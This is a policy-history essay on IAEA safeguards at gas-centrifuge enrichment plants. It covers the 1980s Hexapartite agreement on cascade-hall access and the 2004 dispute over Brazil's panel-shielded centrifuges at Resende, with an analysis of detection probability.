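Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands wanted to negotiate as a bloc but could not agree among themselves. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that they spent much of the project's first year trying to reconcile their positions, sometimes without any success. By late 1981 the Dutch government was threatening to conclude a facility attachment for Almelo on its own, against the positions of Britain and West Germany, which both took the threat seriously. A facility attachment is the part of a state's subsidiary arrangements that covers one plant, including its strategic points.

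The Netherlands owed the IAEA an agreement about Almelo, but the technology in the hall belonged to Britain and West Germany as well. Any inspector the Dutch admitted would see equipment that the British and Germans also wanted to protect. Any Dutch concession would also have set an awkward precedent for the plant that Urenco was planning at Gronau, on the German side of the border.

The six governments and two inspectorates reached a joint conclusion on 4 February 1983, and the project closed in March. Although the HSP was meant to be a technical forum, Walker's seminar summary attributes the outcome on cascade access largely to political compromise. So there is no reason to treat the numbers in the agreement as the result of a calculation.

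### What inspectors do outside and inside the hall

The project's own account of the agreement is Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1983). Menzel describes the problem as achieving effective and credible safeguards while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on the operator, and concludes that limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) was the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT states.

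The agreement divides inspection work between the inside and outside of the cascade hall. Outside, inspectors check the material balance by traditional means and use seals and cameras to make sure nothing changes between visits. The HSP also agreed that inspectors should have the opportunity to verify feed before it enters the process, and product and tails before they leave the plant. This gives the IAEA nearly everything it needs to detect diversion of declared uranium. The operator reveals little, because cylinders of UF6 are much the same everywhere, but it may have to hold some back until an inspector comes.

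Inside, inspectors look mainly for signs of HEU production. They follow an agreed walking route that lets them see the pipes but not the sensitive equipment. Such a route would have been fairly easy to arrange at Portsmouth, because the main header pipes ran along a wall at the edge of the cascade area. It is harder to arrange where pipes and machines are mixed together. An operator who controls the route could also use it to keep inspectors away from an illicit connection. The route's value for inspection therefore depends on how well the inspectorate checked the building before agreeing to it.

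Inspectors can compare the pipework with reference photographs. Few people could remember the layout of a hall full of similar pipes from one visit to the next, and the next visitor may be a different inspector. The photographs stay at the plant, so nobody can copy them from a file in Vienna or study them at leisure. A seal on the storage cabinet can help inspectors confirm that nobody has replaced a photograph since their last visit.

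The HSP also recommended a yes/no measurement of the gas. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper, the instrument should verify only that the product is below 20% uranium-235. The operator does not have to reveal the exact enrichment in a given pipe, information that could help a competitor work out how the cascade performs. But a plant licensed to make 5% material would also pass the test while making 15% material, which needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade.

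### Why two hours

The operator must let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of their request. The request can come during an announced routine inspection or on an unannounced visit (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). So an operator who knows that inspectors are coming on Tuesday to weigh cylinders does not know whether they will also ask to see the hall.

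Two hours is enough time to hide secrets that are merely in view. Staff can switch off a control screen, put away drawings, cover a machine that is open for repair, and find an escort. If the rule required immediate entry, the operator would have to either keep everything covered all year, which would hinder maintenance, or accept that a visitor might see something secret.

Rebuilding pipework takes much longer. The process gas is toxic and reacts with moisture in the air, so to change a pipe, staff have to shut down that part of the plant, remove the gas, close the openings and test the joints for leaks. If they had altered several cascades, they would have to do this many times, and the result would have to match the photographs. An operator who started when the inspectors arrived at the gate would almost certainly still be at work when they reached the hall. Keeping the inspectors out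 past the two hours would not help much either, since they could report the delay as a failure to admit them.

The rule works less well against equipment that is easy to move. Staff can close a valve in seconds, and in two hours they could disconnect a cylinder and take it elsewhere. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations that the IAEA could switch on as soon as it announced an inspection. The cameras would record anyone removing an undeclared cylinder before the inspectors arrived. Surprise visits to the hall therefore depend on somebody also watching the places where uranium enters and leaves the process.

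Gordon and colleagues had already written in 1981 that the inspectorate would not need to give any significant notice if plant staff carried the instruments and the inspector never entered a sensitive area. The two-hour delay comes from letting a person in. An inspectorate that could do the same job with instruments alone would not need the delay, as long as it trusted the instruments.

### How often inspectors may come

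For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes SWU a year (1 million kg SWU), the HSP expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the cascade areas and 4 to 12 inside. It chose intermittent inspection over a permanent presence, so the operator has to provide escorts and prepare the cascade hall only a few times a year, and inspectors have fewer chances to learn how the machines perform.

Four visits a year, the lower end of the range, is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's goal of detecting HEU production within a month, because the average gap between visits is three months. Twelve visits would match the goal on average, but some gaps would still be longer than a month if the dates were random, and the operator could predict the visits if they were regular. The compromise makes more sense as a deterrent, because an operator planning a month of illicit production cannot know whether inspectors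 will come during that month, and would lose a great deal if they did.

In practice the IAEA settled near the middle of the range. Boyer and colleagues report that in 2006 it was making 6 to 10 LFUA visits a year outside its scheduled inspections. With the monthly checks and the annual stocktaking, it visited a plant 17 to 21 times a year.

The reference to 1,000 tonnes SWU is out of date because Urenco's plants have grown to several times that size. A larger plant needs less time, or a smaller share of its machines, to produce a significant quantity. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse of such plants and concluded that detecting HEU production in time is a challenge.

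### The same rules for every technology holder

The HSP concluded that the approach should apply equally to all technology holders. This may have mattered to the companies as much as any of the physical protections. If Urenco alone had opened its halls, it would have run a risk that its Japanese and American competitors avoided. Once all of them had accepted the same visits, none could gain an advantage by holding out for better terms. Inspectors benefited too, because an operator could no longer refuse a request by arguing that a rival had never had to accept it.

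All six governments undertook to adopt the approach at their current and future centrifuge plants, including Britain and the United States, which as nuclear-weapon states were not obliged by the NPT to accept inspections. They agreed to this without settling the argument that had held up the talks, over whether the IAEA had a general right to search for undeclared activity. A visit to the hall to look for HEU is in effect such a search, but West Germany and Japan could accept specific visits to specific plants without conceding the general right.

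The equality extended only to the governments that took part in the talks. The Soviet Union, which by then had large centrifuge plants, did not. Neither did Brazil, whose military had begun its secret programme the year before the talks opened. The IAEA later had to work out different arrangements for centrifuge plants in China, Brazil and Iran.

### Undeclared feed

The HSP did not deal with undeclared feed. If an operator enriched unrecorded uranium only to the plant's normal level, the pipework would match the photographs and the yes/no measurement would correctly show LEU.

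Surplus LEU was on the agenda from the start. Gordon and colleagues had listed it among the three things that effective safeguards should rule out. Entry to the hall helped less with surplus LEU than with the other two, so a negotiation centred on the hall was poorly suited to solving the problem. A solution would have required closer supervision of the stations, and several governments already doubted that the IAEA should look for undeclared material.

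The omission was serious. Boyer and colleagues consider a plant of 1,000 tonnes SWU whose operator has understated its capacity by 20% and uses the undeclared capacity to make LEU. The operator could produce a significant quantity in about 19 days. They add that the IAEA could not detect such production with its 17 to 21 trips a year, and that the agency did not address the problem in earnest until a meeting in April 2005, 22 years after the HSP ended.

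Their remedy is a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer into which the operator enters which cylinder is connected to which station, when staff connected it and what it weighs. The operator cannot revise an entry later. Inspectors then arrive at random and compare the stations with the latest entries, so an extra cylinder is either in the record or they can see that it is missing from it. Inspectors could also enter the cascade hall on these visits. One of the three, David Gordon, had already proposed a version for Portsmouth with a colleague in 1984, a year after the HSP finished. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists electronic mailboxes for declaring cylinder movements among the equipment a new plant might include.

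### Was the partnership worth the delay?

Walker finds it more persuasive that the partnership among Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands was valuable for non-proliferation in itself and, together with the limited access worked out in the HSP, was worth more than anything the Dutch could have negotiated alone. He also considers a weaker reading, that the partnership delayed safeguards at Almelo because the Dutch could not settle with the inspectorates until their partners agreed.

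The first reading is right about the quarrel among the three partners, but the quarrel explains only part of the delay. By Walker's account, disputes among states and inspectorates had prevented agreement for more than a decade before the HSP began. The trouble he documents among the partners fell in the project's first year, and the whole project took less than two and a half years. Even if the partners had agreed from the start, they would still have had to settle with the United States, Japan, Australia and two inspectorates. The dispute still did harm, because while it lasted inspectors had no settled way to check the hall at Almelo for HEU.

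The second reading depends on what would have happened if the Dutch had carried out their threat. They might have got inspectors into Almelo a year or two sooner, perhaps with more generous access. But the arrangement would not have bound Britain or West Germany, which might well have resisted it at Capenhurst and Gronau. Japan and the United States would have had no reason to copy it. A slower agreement that covered all six technology holders was probably the better outcome.

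It is harder to accept that the partnership was valuable in itself. A government that shares its enrichment company with two others would struggle to misuse a plant without them noticing. But shared technology has to be protected in several countries, and A.Q. Khan took his centrifuge designs from a contractor to this partnership. He did so before the HSP, and no rule about inspectors would have stopped him. The case for Walker's second reading therefore rests mainly on the breadth of the agreement.

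### Later plants

The United States cancelled the Portsmouth centrifuge plant, which had been the example in the American proposals, in 1985, before it began commercial operation. Japan opened a commercial plant at Rokkasho in 1992. The IAEA applied the HSP approach in Japan with some local variations. Japan had developed its own centrifuges, so the approach evidently did not depend on the details of Urenco's machines.

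Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, uses essentially the same centrifuges as its European plants, and the HSP approach would suit it technically, but inspectors may not come. Durst and colleagues explain that the United States keeps a list of eligible facilities from which the IAEA may choose. Once the IAEA selects a plant, the American authorities have 45 days to supply its design information. The IAEA must weigh each selection against its other work, since an inspector sent to New Mexico is not available for a plant in a country without nuclear weapons. But if it rarely selects American plants, equal treatment means little to their competitors in Germany and the Netherlands. Delegates at Urenco's 2009 conference complained of this imbalance.

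At Almelo and Gronau, the binding documents are the safeguards agreement with Euratom and its Additional Protocol. The HSP text is a model that each plant's arrangements can draw on, and in 2009 the IAEA still followed its basic approach at both plants, with some enhancements. Inspectors have gained several tools since 1983. From the mid-1990s they could take environmental samples inside and outside the halls, which can reveal traces of HEU long after an operator has stopped making it. By 2012, Laughter and colleagues also listed short-notice random inspections and monitors that run without an inspector present, along with LFUA. Capenhurst comes under Britain's voluntary offer, so the IAEA decides whether to inspect it, as it does in New Mexico.

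## Brazil's shielded centrifuges at Resende, 2004

Brazil did not take part in the Hexapartite talks and never committed to following their rules. In 2000 its state nuclear fuel company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), hired the Brazilian navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges of the navy's own design. When IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in early 2004, they found the centrifuges behind panels.

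### The navy's pilot plant

In 1988 Brazil inaugurated a pilot enrichment plant at Aramar, the navy's research centre in the state of São Paulo. The IAEA let the navy shield a group of centrifuges there for several years, according to *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science* by Gary Milhollin and Liz Palmer. In 2004 Brazilian officials cited this precedent to argue that hiding their machines from inspectors had done no harm, as Morrison recounts in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

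The pilot plant at Aramar was small, but its product could be sensitive. ABACC (2003) reported that it had been working out how to safeguard the production there of uranium enriched to 19.9%, just below the threshold for HEU. Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, listed the instruments that ABACC and the IAEA shared. Those at Aramar included surveillance cameras, a neutron detector and a gamma-ray scanner. Apart from general-purpose tools, he listed only a camera system for the commercial plant.

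Milhollin and Palmer thought Aramar was a poor precedent because of the difference in scale. Inspectors who cannot see the machines have to rely more on the material balance. The amount of uranium unaccounted for is small at a pilot plant with few centrifuges, but it could be considerable at a commercial plant. Inspectors there would find it harder to tell whether the missing uranium was stuck in the pipes or had gone somewhere else.

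### The date of the first refusal

February 2004 is the best-supported date for when Brazil first kept inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at Resende, though published accounts disagree. According to Agência Brasil, the state news agency, the science ministry confirmed that April that inspectors had visited in February and March and had been free to see everything except the centrifuges. An AFP report in Dawn, *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), gives the same two months. Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*, wrote on 12 October that the refusals had begun eight months earlier, which also points to February.

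The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* dates the start of the dispute to April, when it says inspectors arrived at the plant. April is probably when the news broke, not when the inspectors visited. The dispute became public on 4 April, when Slevin's *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* reported in the *Washington Post* that the IAEA had sent inspectors to Resende "in recent months". The association also wrote that Brazil had restricted inspectors to the area around the plant and to monitoring uranium as it came and went. The enrichment plant had no uranium to monitor yet, so this must describe what Brazil was offering for later.

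COHA, the Council on Hemispheric Affairs in Washington, places the refusal in 2003. That year may be right for the disagreement, though not for the visits. In 2003 ABACC was already discussing how to inspect the plant, and Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, later said that negotiations had broken off that June and resumed only in September 2004, according to *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (Gutierres and Malavolta, 2004).

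Other Brazilian officials described a less complete break. On 5 April 2004 the foreign ministry said Brazil was discussing safeguards for Resende with both inspectorates, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note on uranium plant* (2004). Campos may have meant only formal negotiations, while technical staff on both sides kept talking.

### From the April reports to the September proposal

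Specialists who had visited the plant described walls around the equipment and coverings draped over it. Morrison writes that the panels hid both the centrifuges' spinning rotors and the casings around them. A senior Brazilian diplomat told Slevin that inspectors could still test the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges, and that "visual access is not indispensable".

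On 14 April, Antonio Guerreiro, a senior foreign ministry official, also told an American delegation that it was too early to safeguard a plant that was not operating. But he said he was completely confident that Brazil would reach an agreement with the IAEA, and the Brazilian side stated on the record that it would do so before the plant started. The US Embassy in Brasilia took this as a sign that IAEA pressure was working (*Cablegate*, 2004).

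ABACC settled its own position over the summer. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) records that in April its governing commission approved a special advisory group's recommendations on Resende, and in July the commission learned that ABACC had added them to its inspection plan. ABACC had also bought equipment for the plant. Talks with the IAEA started from this plan when they resumed.

Brazil's new proposal, made in September, was to slightly lower the panels, about two metres high, that surrounded the centrifuges. Inspectors could then see the tubes leading to and from the machines, but the machines would stay hidden. An unnamed Brazilian official described the proposal in NotiEn's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004). On 23 September, Campos discussed inspections with the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, at a conference in Austria.

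### What inspectors saw in October

Three inspectors, from the United States, France and South Africa, came to Resende on 19 October, accompanied by officials from ABACC and Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission. Brazil could have objected to any of the inspectors, and two came from countries with their own enrichment industries, so Brazil evidently was not relying on nationality to protect its secrets.

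The inspectors had to check whether the building matched the design information Brazil had given the IAEA, and whether the covers would hinder future inspections. They could see the pipes, valves and connections, but not the centrifuge casings. Reporters had to stay away and the IAEA declined to comment on the arrangement, so this description comes largely from Brazilian officials. Nobody published how far Brazil had lowered the panels.

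Some later accounts say that Brazil was hiding the magnetic bearings, and others that it was hiding the whole machine, but both can be true. Brazil said its design was valuable because of the bearings, and a panel high enough to cover them would also cover most of the casing. The difference matters for inspection because a two-metre panel also hides the space around the machine, which a small cover over a bearing would leave in view.

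The day before the visit, the energy commission's president, Odair Gonçalves, said the IAEA no longer demanded complete access. Diplomats had expected Brazil and the IAEA to sign a written agreement around this time, but the two sides did not sign one.

### The agreement in principle

IAEA staff returned on 16–18 November to verify the design. On 24 November Campos announced that Brazil had the IAEA's approval to start enriching uranium. The same day an IAEA spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said her colleagues were still assessing how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. Campos apparently treated approval of the design as approval of the whole arrangement.

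On 25 November, ElBaradei told reporters that the IAEA had reached "an agreement in principle" with Brazil. He was confident that it would allow credible inspections while protecting commercially sensitive information, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. The paperwork seems to have lagged. According to US Embassy Brasilia's *Brazil and the IAEA*, Santiago Mourão, who handled disarmament at Brazil's foreign ministry, told American diplomats that as far as he knew Brazil was still waiting for a formal reply, and he called the pending agreement routine and technical.

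Fiori (2004), in *Uranium enrichment tests will get underway in Brazil in December*, reported that the two sides still had to settle how often inspectors would come and how many samples they would take. They would do this while INB tested the plant, which INB expected to take six to eight months. The frequency of visits had been one of the main points of the Hexapartite bargain. The IAEA gave up some of its leverage by letting the Resende plant start before settling that question.

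### Which terms are public

The agreement itself is confidential, as IAEA agreements of this kind usually are. Officials and the trade press have disclosed four elements:

- Inspectors can see the pipes and valves but not the machines. Morrison cites a report that Brazil agreed to make the panels smaller.
- The IAEA dropped its request for total and unrestricted access.
- Inspectors apply extra containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.
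- Brazil may cover the bearings in the first module, a block of four cascades, but must redesign the casings for later modules.

Squassoni and Fite took their description of the redesign from a trade newsletter dated 8 November 2004, more than two weeks before ElBaradei's announcement, so the final text may differ. The redesign was probably meant to make the casing hide the bearings. Inspectors could then look at a complete machine without learning much, and INB would not need panels.

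The public does not know the route inspectors follow, the exact size of the panels, how many visits take place, how much notice Brazil receives, or whether inspectors can ever have a panel removed if something looks wrong. Peixoto's slides show that by 2010 the two inspectorates were planning to train staff for announced and unannounced inspections at Brazil's enrichment plants, with part of the course at Resende.

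Formal agreements could take years. According to the same slides, Brazil had 12 facility attachments in force and 13 still under negotiation at the start of 2010. Inspectors can work without a finished attachment, but outsiders cannot assume that every point left open in 2004 was settled soon afterwards.

### Brazil's case

Brazil based its legal argument on the secrecy clauses of its 1991 safeguards agreement, but the same agreement obliges the IAEA to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The text alone therefore could not settle the dispute, and the main question was whether inspectors needed to see the centrifuges to verify this.

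Brazil said inspectors did not need to see the centrifuges, because they could check what went in and what came out. This was its weakest argument in the spring, since an operator could feed in uranium that inspectors did not know about. The September proposal made the argument considerably stronger by letting inspectors see the pipes. They could then look for unexplained connections, which are most of what they look for in cascade halls elsewhere.

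Brazil also had a practical reason for making the panels permanent. Squassoni and Fite report that it feared the two-hour delay allowed under the Hexapartite rules would not give it enough time to cover its machines. That is plausible if the secret was visible on every centrifuge, because staff could hardly screen several cascades in two hours.

The secret's value is harder to judge because sources report Brazil's claim differently. Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* says Brazil claimed its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than anything previously possible. Morrison reports the claim as 25% better than existing centrifuges, and NotiEn as 30% more efficient than American enrichment plants. The last would not be impressive, because the United States was then enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older process that uses far more electricity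 than centrifuges do.

Brazil also didn't expect the plant to save much money at first. The plant cost about $180 million to build, and Brazil expected to save $10 million to $12 million a year by enriching its own fuel. At that rate, it would take at least 15 years to recover the construction cost, excluding operating costs. Prestige was probably a stronger motive than profit. Brazil wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and some of its officials believed that nuclear capability would help it get one.

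### The IAEA's case

Fleming said inspectors needed to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert anything from the plant. The Arms Control Association noted that this was consistent with what the IAEA required elsewhere, and ElBaradei said Brazil should not be an exception to the rules.

Milhollin and Palmer warned that Brazil could connect the covered centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium and pass the plant off as less efficient than it was. Their article appeared on 22 October, three days after the inspectors' visit, but they wrote it before the visit and assumed the screen would hide the centrifuges completely. Lowering the panels answered only part of their objection, because someone could still try to make a connection in the space that remained covered.

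Diplomats told Slevin that the IAEA also wanted to see the centrifuges because it was investigating nuclear supply networks, including A.Q. Khan's, and wanted to know where Brazil's programme had got its technology. This gave some support to the Brazilian complaint that the demand for visual access was politically motivated, since an inspector can check for HEU by looking at the pipes, without seeing the centrifuges.

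Accepting the Additional Protocol would have given Brazil firmer legal ground for its panels, since the protocol expressly provides for managed access. In April 2004 Brazilian diplomats questioned the Americans closely about how managed access worked. But the protocol would also have opened more of Brazil's nuclear programme to inspection. In October the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil meant to delay signing because it did not want to reveal its technological advances (Marra 2004, *Amorim*).

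### Why both sides settled

In April, Brazil's science ministry was planning to begin experimental operation of the plant in October, and each month without an inspection agreement delayed the start. The IAEA does not license nuclear plants, and Brazil could keep the plant outside routine safeguards until uranium arrived. But if INB had introduced uranium without an agreed way to inspect the plant, the IAEA might have had to report that it could not verify what happened to the material.

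Such a report would have been especially awkward that year because a Brazilian diplomat, Sérgio Duarte, was to chair the 2005 NPT review conference. John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, publicly urged Brazil to settle the matter before it overshadowed the conference.

ABACC made it easier for Brazil to hold out. By July ABACC had its own inspection plan for the plant, so Brazil could say that one international inspectorate was already satisfied. ABACC's Argentine inspectors also had good reason to be thorough, given the two countries' old rivalry. But ABACC's approval was less independent than it looked, because two Brazilian officials, Guerreiro and Gonçalves, held two of the four seats on its governing commission and helped to approve the plan while also presenting Brazil's case to the Americans and the press. ABACC's present secretary, Marco Marzo, describes it as independent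 of both governments (Marzo (2025)), which may well be true of its daily inspections.

The United States could have given the IAEA more support, but its officials repeatedly said in public that the matter was for Brazil and the IAEA to resolve. In April, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said that the United States would not tell Brazil what to do, according to Agência Brasil's *US Energy secretary says his visit not connected to nuclear inspection* (2004). On 5 October, two weeks before inspectors saw the pipes, Secretary of State Colin Powell said he was sure that Brazil was not thinking about nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.

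The same newspaper wrote in November that Washington had pressed Brazil to give inspectors full access. The April cable records a milder approach, in which John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, urged Brazil to speed up its talks with the IAEA and assured it that the IAEA could keep secrets. Guerreiro acknowledged that the pressure on Brazil came from the IAEA, not the United States. American officials may have become firmer by November, but they had already indicated publicly that Brazil would face few consequences for refusing.

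Wolfsthal and Williams criticized this as extremely passive for a government that claimed to put nonproliferation first. They were right that it weakened the IAEA's bargaining position. But American officials had no evidence that Brazil was seeking a bomb, and confronting Brazil's government publicly might have made it harder for it to concede on the pipes.

### Compromise or concession?

Both the IAEA and Brazil compromised. The IAEA had asked for full visual access and accepted a partial view, so NotiEn's headline that it had backed down was fair in that respect. Brazil had offered tests on the uranium and the surroundings in the spring, and by November it had agreed to show the pipework and accept closer surveillance of the points where gas enters and leaves.

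The result was a reasonable compromise for detecting HEU production. Inspectors gained a view of the pipes, which they needed more than a view of the centrifuges. The extra surveillance also covered the places where an operator would most likely introduce undeclared uranium. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the approach was adequate, although they had negotiated it and were unlikely to criticize it.

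The Resende arrangement was a concession on equal treatment, because Brazil, unlike the Hexapartite governments, held out for its own arrangement and got it. German, Dutch and Japanese operators also keep sensitive equipment out of inspectors' sight, but mainly by routing inspectors around it and by covering or removing it before a visit, whereas the covers at Resende are a fixed part of the hall.

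Fixed covers make surprise visits less useful, because the operator knows which space inspectors will not see and does not have to move anything hidden there when they arrive. If INB had to redesign the casings of later modules, the IAEA limited this weakness to the first part of the plant. Otherwise, the IAEA accepted it in the later modules too.

### Would Iran claim the same treatment?

Much of the alarm about Resende came from concern about Iran. Iran had hidden an enrichment programme for 18 years and was building a plant for thousands of centrifuges at Natanz. Milhollin and Palmer argued that if Brazil could keep inspectors away from its machines, Iran could demand the same, because the NPT gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. James Goodby, a former American nuclear negotiator, told Slevin that the same rules had to apply to friends and adversaries.

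Critics worried about two precedents: that inspectors might accept covered centrifuges, and that a country without an enrichment industry might be allowed to start one. On 11 February 2004, about when Brazil first refused access, President George W. Bush had proposed to stop more countries from enriching uranium. Resende undermined that proposal whether or not Brazil covered its machines, so full visual access would not have satisfied those who objected to the plant itself.

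The legal argument for allowing Iran the same panels as Brazil is only partly convincing. Both countries had similar basic agreements with the IAEA, and both could invoke the protection of industrial secrets. But those agreements protect secrets only as long as the IAEA can still verify what it needs to, and it had many more unanswered questions about Iran. Brazil had been open about its plans to enrich uranium since the early 1990s, and nobody had found it in violation of the NPT. The IAEA could therefore have applied the same rule to both countries and still refused Iran the panels. Powell said he did not expect the arrangement to give Iran or North Korea any extra bargaining power.

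This distinction would have been harder to defend politically. Inspectors are supposed to base their conclusions on evidence, and trust in Brazil is not evidence that a Brazilian plant is used only for peaceful purposes. At the IAEA's annual conference in September 2004, Campos had also defended every state's right to peaceful enrichment, just after the IAEA had asked Iran to suspend its programme. Iran could have cited that statement even if it had no interest in hiding its centrifuges behind panels.

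The feared precedent was legally possible, but it had little to do with what Iran most wanted. In November 2004, Iran's immediate concern was whether it could enrich uranium at all. On the day Campos announced Brazil's deal, Iran was trying to exempt 24 centrifuges from a freeze it had agreed with the European Union. Iran later complained about leaked reports, sabotage and the disclosure of sensitive locations, but those complaints did not depend on Brazil's example either.

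### The plant since 2005

INB had hoped to begin testing in December 2004 but did not introduce uranium gas until February 2005. By that autumn it had commissioned only one cascade and was building the second. The official inauguration followed on 6 May 2006.

Some of those who warned about the plant in 2004 had assumed it would grow much faster. Milhollin and Palmer calculated that it could make enough material for five or six warheads a year at first, and for 53 to 63 a year by 2014. They assumed that INB would reach an annual capacity of 20,000 SWU with the first cascade and 200,000 SWU by 2014, and would use all of it for weapons. INB itself expected in 2005 to have all four modules running by 2015.

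INB has since finished what it calls the first stage of the plant (Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*). It then hired Amazul to work on the next phase (World Nuclear News' *INB and Amazul sign contract for next Resende phase*). Newton Costa, who headed Amazul, said the expansion would let INB supply the Angra power stations on its own, so the first stage evidently could not. INB's president still described the technology as "100% national", much as Campos had in 2004.

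Inspections appear to have become routine. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes good coordination with the IAEA and successful joint inspections that year, including unannounced and short-notice random ones. Marzo said in April 2025 that ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it was founded, over 350 of them unannounced and most of them with the IAEA. These totals cover every kind of nuclear plant in both countries, so they do not show how often inspectors enter the cascade hall at Resende. ABACC recently trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, in a course held partly at Resende.

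Brazil has continued to resist the Additional Protocol. It argues that mutual inspection through ABACC is a substitute, according to Hiroshima for Peace. ABACC gives Brazil a second set of inspectors, but they mainly check declared material and plants, while the protocol is meant to detect undeclared ones.

The navy's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem than the panels. Brazil's safeguards agreement allows it to use nuclear material for submarine propulsion under special procedures that it must arrange with the IAEA, and talks on these began in 2022. The navy will want to protect the design of the reactor and its fuel. Inspectors at Resende can measure the uranium going into and coming out of the covered machines, but they cannot visit a submarine on patrol, so they may have to wait months or years to check that its fuel is still there.

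## Whether inspectors with a restricted view can detect misuse

In 2004, a Brazilian diplomat said inspectors at Resende did not have to see the centrifuges, while the IAEA's spokeswoman said they did if they were to be "absolutely sure". Neither statement indicates how likely inspectors are to catch an operator who cheats. Inspection planners try to estimate this, and their calculations suggest that covering the machines makes some kinds of cheating harder to detect but makes almost no difference to others.

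### Detection probability, certainty and deterrence

A detection probability is the chance that inspectors would discover a particular violation if it occurred. It means little without a stated amount of uranium and a deadline. Boyer and colleagues give the IAEA's goal for a significant quantity of LEU as a 50% chance of detection within a year. For HEU, the deadline is one month and the goal is "high confidence", for which they give no percentage.

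According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years on detection goals and gave the IAEA its numbers in 1977. The group also set a goal for false alarms, since inspectors who often accused honest operators would soon lose credibility. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

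A 50% detection probability means that inspections would catch a cheating state half the time, not that there is a 50% chance the state is honest. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is secretly making surplus LEU. If inspections with a 50% detection probability find nothing for a year, the government should lower its estimate to about 5%. The clean result is useful evidence, but most of the government's confidence that its neighbour is honest still comes from what it believed before.

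Inspectors cannot offer certainty even where they can see everything. The IAEA accepts in its 2022 glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and aims for "credible assurances" instead. By that standard, it was unreasonable to expect the inspections at Resende to make anyone "absolutely sure", with or without panels.

Deterrence depends on how likely the operator thinks it is to be caught and on what it would lose if it were. A 50% risk might deter a government that relies on foreign trade and allies, but not one that expects a war. The glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it is expected to grow as the IAEA gets better at detection.

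### The argument about a hidden supply

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by Milhollin and Palmer, makes the best-known argument against the panels. It warns that Brazil could feed the covered centrifuges from a hidden supply of uranium, blame the low declared output on inefficient machines, and build up a secret stock of LEU. No rule required Brazil to enrich a set amount, so low output would not be a violation.

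Milhollin and Palmer also doubted Brazil's reason for the screen, because the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. They thought Brazil was more likely to be hiding where its design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Milhollin and Palmer cited a trade newsletter as evidence that he and others had also helped Brazil. Even if this was true, it would not show that Brazil was diverting uranium, because a state can hide a copied machine and still declare all the uranium that passes through it.

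Brazil's government called the article "pure fantasy", according to the magazine Brazzil. Arms Control Wonk's *Brazil*, a blog post from the same time, quotes the president of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, who blamed misinformation or "shadowy interests". The post suggests that he may have had a point, and argues that the article was political but presented as technical. It also disputes that Brazil's case sets a precedent for Iran, because Brazil and Argentina have a unique agreement with the IAEA and ABACC. However, Iran's agreement also protected industrial secrets.

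None of these replies addresses the hidden supply. The November 2004 settlement partly addressed it by letting inspectors see the pipes and adding surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

A bigger weakness in Milhollin and Palmer's argument is that they blame the screen too much. Understating a plant's capacity is a real way to cheat, but an operator can do it without a screen. Marvin Miller, an analyst whom Cochran quotes at length, noted that the IAEA could not verify the stated capacity of any centrifuge plant. Taking down the panels at Resende would not have solved this, because a visitor cannot tell from the outside of a centrifuge how much uranium it enriches.

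### The forecast and the plant INB built

The article attracted attention mainly for its warhead figures, which assumed that the plant would reach 200,000 SWU a year by 2014. Milhollin and Palmer expected it to reach 100,000 SWU a year by 2010, enough for 26 to 31 warheads a year.

INB built the plant far more slowly than Milhollin and Palmer had forecast. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Brazil adds centrifuges to its enrichment plant* (2018), four cascades had a total capacity of 17,000 SWU a year in 2014, about a twelfth of the forecast. By Milhollin and Palmer's ratio, that was enough for about five warheads a year. Capacity reached about 35,000 SWU a year in 2018, with a seventh cascade. By November 2022 it was 50,000 SWU a year, according to the Panel's *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende plant* (2022), half of what Milhollin and Palmer had expected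 by 2010.

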